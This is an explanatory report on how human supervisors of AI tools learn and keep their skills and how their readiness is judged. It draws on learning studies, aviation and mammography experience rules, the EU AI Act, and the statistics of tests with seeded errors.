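People have also done worse after losing AI help in tasks other than programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading test with 168 people, in which those who had used AI solved 76% of the final problems without it, compared with 89% for people who had never had it. The AI users also skipped more problems. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people's results with AI overstated how well they would do without it. An employer who sees only a trainee's assisted work could therefore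 overestimate what the trainee can do alone.

### When AI helps people learn

Some studies have found that AI helps learners or does them no harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it. On tests taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay task scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used it asked for explanations. The benefit faded for the few who had it write the essay.

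*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners who had learned programming with a code generator did about as well on tests without it as beginners who had not used one, both immediately after training and a week later. But their training also included changing code by hand, so they had practised what the tests required.

These results fit Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where people learned more if they used the assistant to understand the work than to avoid it. The tests also measured different things, since knowing facts about a topic is not the same as being able to find an error. Debugging was the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

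AI help may hinder learning less among people who already know the subject. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming-contest website. Ordinary users whose practice showed signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those who had reached elite competitions. This was not an experiment, so people who were improving slowly may have turned to AI for help.

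None of these studies followed beginners through months of AI-assisted work and then tested how many of the AI's errors they caught. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while data from everyday AI use covers many people but does not show what they learn.

### Which supervisors need hands-on practice

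Some supervisors can only stop a tool or call for help, so they never have to take over its task. An airport screener who sends a marked bag for a hand search needs to recognise danger, which she can learn from examples, but she does not need to know how to defuse a bomb. Similarly, an accountant can reject a script that produces the wrong total and ask a programmer to fix it.

Hands-on practice may help a supervisor when the first sign of trouble is a change in how a process behaves, as in Kessel and Wickens's experiment. To notice the change, she has to know how the process normally responds. Practice probably matters less when she can compare a finished result with records or examples.

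People can also use an aid and keep the ability to work without it. In the first Berlin life-support experiment of 2012, only students with the most automated aid had trouble when they returned to manual work. But all the Berlin students had practised by hand before they received an aid, so the experiments did not test people who had never learned the task.

The design of the aid may also matter. Gawron describes an experiment in which 30 maritime students dealt with faults on a simulated ship. One aid required them to enter readings before it gave advice, while the other diagnosed the fault automatically. Although both gave the same advice, students with the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions. After the aids were removed, students who had entered readings solved problems more systematically. Leaving part of the diagnosis to the supervisor may therefore give her practice while she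 works.

The need for hands-on practice depends on what the supervisor has to do:

| Supervisor's job | Need for hands-on practice | Time it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the tool when its result is visibly wrong | Probably none | None |
| Stop the tool when a process behaves strangely | Useful during training | No extra time if it replaces some of the monitoring practice |
| Correct the tool's work | Needed at first, then occasionally | About 10 extra minutes for each short program written by hand |
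| Take over in an emergency | Needed at first, then regularly | About four hours for the Berlin simulation, but months or years for an aircraft |

These times are only a rough guide, because no experiment has compared different amounts of hands-on practice for the same supervisory job. It is also unclear how often a supervisor should repeat the practice. The decline in pilots' mental skills after four months suggests that practising once a year would be too infrequent for emergencies.

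The extra time it takes to keep up a skill also depends on how good the tool is. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, a program took about 25 minutes to write by hand and 15 minutes with the chatbot. A developer who wrote one program in ten by hand would spend about 7% more time than one who always used the chatbot. If a better tool required only two minutes of her attention per program, ten programs would take her 20 minutes, and writing one of them by hand would more than double that, to about 43 minutes.

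## How it is decided that a learner is ready

An employer can decide whether a learner is ready to supervise alone by counting her hours of experience, testing what she knows, or testing how many of the tool's errors she catches. American aviation and mammography regulators rely heavily on minimum experience requirements. The EU's AI Act requires supervisors to be competent but does not specify how to measure their competence.

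### Required hours for airline pilots

An American airline pilot who moves to a new type of aircraft takes a course and passes a check before flying it in airline service. Even then, she flies under restrictions that end at different points. CustomsMobile's *Title 14*, a copy of the federal aviation rules, gives these requirements for jets:

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Supervised flying | 25 hours with a check pilot, who assesses other pilots, or 15 for a first officer moving from another jet; at least four flights |
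| Consolidation | 100 hours of airline flying within 120 days, including the supervised hours |
| Crew pairing | At least one of the two pilots must have 75 hours on the type |
| Difficult conditions | The captain must usually take off and land if the first officer has under 100 hours |
| Recent practice | Three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days |

A pilot who needs more than 120 days can get 30 more if she takes refresher training or a check pilot finds that she is still proficient. Even the most advanced simulators cannot replace the supervised flying or the 100 hours, according to a later copy of the rules on CustomsMobile.

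The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced the consolidation and pairing rules in the 1990s. The FAA's *Pilot Operating and Experience Requirements* (1995) traces them to two accidents. In Denver in 1987, a DC-9 crashed on takeoff. Both pilots were new to the type, and the first officer, who was at the controls, had not flown for 24 days. In the second accident, in New York in 1989, the first officer was making his first unsupervised takeoff in a Boeing 737 after 39 days without flying. A committee of government and industry representatives recommended the new rules the following year.

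The accidents are a reason not to pair two newcomers, but they do not show that 75 hours is the right limit. Alaska Airlines objected that the figure seemed arbitrary and asked whether a longer period would improve safety. United Airlines and two airline associations accepted that it might be arbitrary but thought it would work. Accident investigators and pilots' organisations wanted at least 100 hours. The FAA kept 75, replying that safety came from the combination of rules, but its reply included no data on how pilots' errors decline with experience.

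Scheduling also influenced the consolidation rule. The FAA argued that 120 days was manageable because the average pilot flew 60 to 70 hours a month. At that rate, a pilot completes the 100 hours in six or seven weeks. Most pilots in the Boeing study struggled with the flight management system for three to six months, so many probably finish consolidation before they feel comfortable with the automation.

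### Required readings for mammograms

An American physician needs eight hours of training before independently reading mammograms from a new imaging method, such as three-dimensional mammography. *Quality standards*, in the government's online rules (the eCFR), requires much more of a physician who is new to mammography. She generally needs either certification in a suitable specialty or three months of formal training, as well as 60 hours of education in mammography and 240 supervised readings done within six months. After that, she must read at least 960 mammograms every two years. If she falls short, she must do up to 240 supervised readings before working alone again.

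The regulation does not explain these numbers. It requires the same eight hours of training for the technologists who take the images and the physicists who test the machines, so the figure looks more like a convention than a measured learning time. The training need not cover the machine a person will use. The FDA, which regulates mammography, accepts from physicists either general training in three-dimensional mammography or training on any three-dimensional system.

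The rules for physicians who read mammograms do not require practice with programs that mark suspicious areas, and reading many mammograms may provide little practice in catching such a program's mistakes. Suppose five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer and the program misses one cancer in five. A physician who reads 960 mammograms in two years would see about five cancers, and the program would miss only about one of them.

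Annual inspections are another safeguard. According to the National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005), inspectors verify staff records and check that each clinic can compare its positive results with later pathology findings. These comparisons can reveal false alarms but not missed cancers, because a missed cancer has no positive result to compare.

### What European law requires

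The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants and many programs that read medical scans. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate.

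Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose supervisors with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support, according to the current text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Neither article sets a minimum number of hours, an examination or a catch rate, so each organisation has to decide what competence its supervisors need. Gaube and colleagues warn that such requirements are hard to turn into testable criteria.

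More specific advice may follow. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on subjects including Article 26.

The amendments also postponed both articles, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The lawmakers said this was because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

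Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers staff who work with any AI system. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the amendments, organisations only have to take measures to support its development, and they need not guarantee "any specific level" for any individual. The lawmakers argued that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller companies. An earlier text from the Council of the EU would have removed the obligation on companies and instead asked governments and the Commission to encourage them to provide AI literacy. A company could now probably comply by offering a suitable course, without testing whether anyone who took it could catch an error.

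### Testing knowledge

A written examination is cheap and can cover failures that are too rare or dangerous to stage. It can also show that a learner does not know the tool's error pattern.

People may know a rule and still not apply it. Some pilots, for example, could explain the automatic throttle but could not use that knowledge when they had to abandon a takeoff. A learner also knows that an examination question contains a problem to solve, while a supervisor at work has to notice the problem herself. Passing the examination is therefore weak evidence that a learner will catch errors, though failing it is a good reason for more training.

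### How many errors a learner has to catch

An examiner can measure the catch rate directly by giving the learner outputs that contain seeded failures. Suppose he wants to show that her catch rate is above 80%. If it were exactly 80%, and each catch were independent of the others, her chance of catching *n* errors in a row would be 0.8ⁿ. He needs enough errors to bring that chance below 5%:

0.8¹³ ≈ 5.5%

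0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4%

So she has to catch 14 errors in a row. Someone with a catch rate of 80% or less would manage this less than once in 20 attempts, which is what 95% confidence means here. Showing a catch rate above 90% takes 29 in a row, because 0.9²⁸ is about 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ is about 4.7%. If the examiner allows one miss, the test has to be longer:

| Catch rate to exceed | Errors needed if she catches all | Errors needed if she misses one |
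|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

Many good supervisors fail short tests. A learner who catches 90% of errors on average has only a 23% chance of catching 14 in a row. Her chance of passing rises to 34% on the test that allows one miss in 22. The examiner would need to include about 80 errors in the test to give her an 80% chance of showing that her catch rate is above 80%.

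Letting people retake the test creates the opposite problem. Someone with a catch rate of exactly 80% has a 4.4% chance of passing the 14-error test on one attempt, but about a 20% chance of passing at least once in five. During a proficiency check, American airline pilots can also repeat a manoeuvre they fail, and the examiner can give them extra training first. This may be good teaching, but it makes a pass weaker evidence of what a pilot could do unaided.

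### Designing the test

The examiner must mix in correct outputs, because a learner who rejects everything would catch all 14 errors. Suppose the test has 140 outputs, 126 of them correct. If she wrongly rejects at most six of the correct ones, the examiner can be 95% confident that her false rejection rate is below 10%. At 30 seconds per output, the test takes 70 minutes.

The test should also include several kinds of error, because its result applies only to errors like those in it. A learner who catches every false alarm but only half of the tool's omissions would get a perfect score on a test of 14 false alarms, but would catch only 75% of errors at work if the tool made both kinds equally often. Showing that she catches more than 80% of each of three kinds would take 14 errors of each, or 42 in all. Some errors should be of kinds the course did not cover, to reveal gaps like the one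 in the 737 MAX course.

People who know they are taking a test tend to watch more closely. Errors make up 10% of the outputs in the 70-minute test, far more than with most tools. Airport research suggests that people more often miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Catching one error may also make the learner more alert to the next, so 14 catches within an hour are weaker evidence than 14 spread over several weeks.

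An examiner can reduce these problems by hiding the errors in ordinary work without announcing when they will appear. At one seeded error per 100 outputs, a learner has to review 1,400 outputs to encounter 14 errors, which takes 28 working days at 50 outputs a day. The examiner also has to remove each seeded error before it does harm, as airports do with the false threats they insert into X-ray images.

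### When a pass expires

A test result applies only to the version of the tool that the learner supervised, since an update can change the pattern of errors. Similarly, pilots' experience on one aircraft may not apply to another. According to the eCFR, hours on one aircraft can count towards another of the same make if the FAA has decided that the two are similar enough. A developer could help employers make a similar judgment about an update by listing the kinds of case that the new version handles worse. Employers could then retest supervisors on only those cases.

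A pass may also stop being reliable after a long period without errors, because the supervisor may have started to check less. Rules requiring recent practice may not prevent this. A pilot can meet the 90-day rule with three routine takeoffs and landings, even in a simulator, without encountering an automation failure.

An employer could keep the evidence current by seeding one failure a week and counting how many of the latest 22 the supervisor caught, which would cover about five months. If she missed more than one, the results would no longer be enough to show a catch rate above 80%. She might need more training, or she might have been unlucky, since even someone who catches 95% of errors would miss two or more of the 22 about 30% of the time.

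### The case for hours and the case for tests

Hours are easy to record and hard to game, since a learner cannot complete 100 hours by memorising answers the night before. Ordinary work also exposes her to situations no examiner thought to include, such as an unusual input that arrives while a colleague is asking for help. An experienced supervisor working beside her can see how she deals with them.

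But supervised hours are expensive. The FAA estimated that its 1995 rules would cost about $45 million over ten years, mainly because of the time check pilots would spend supervising captains. Hours also don't guarantee enough of the practice that matters. A pilot on long routes could complete 25 hours with very few takeoffs and landings, which is one reason the FAA also set a minimum number of flights. A rule for supervisors of AI could require a minimum number of errors caught as well as hours worked.

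Tests with planted errors measure whether a learner can catch mistakes, which is what the employer needs to know, and a fast learner does not have to wait for others to catch up. Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to real work, since airport screeners who found more inserted threats also did better in covert tests. But realistic errors take effort to make, learners may warn one another about them, and examiners can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of.

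Employers can combine both methods by giving a new supervisor responsibility in stages. Under the American rules, a first officer with fewer than 100 hours may land in calm, clear weather but usually not in a crosswind above 15 knots. Similarly, a hospital could let a new supervisor handle routine scans alone after passing a test, while a senior colleague continues to review the urgent ones until the new supervisor has more experience.
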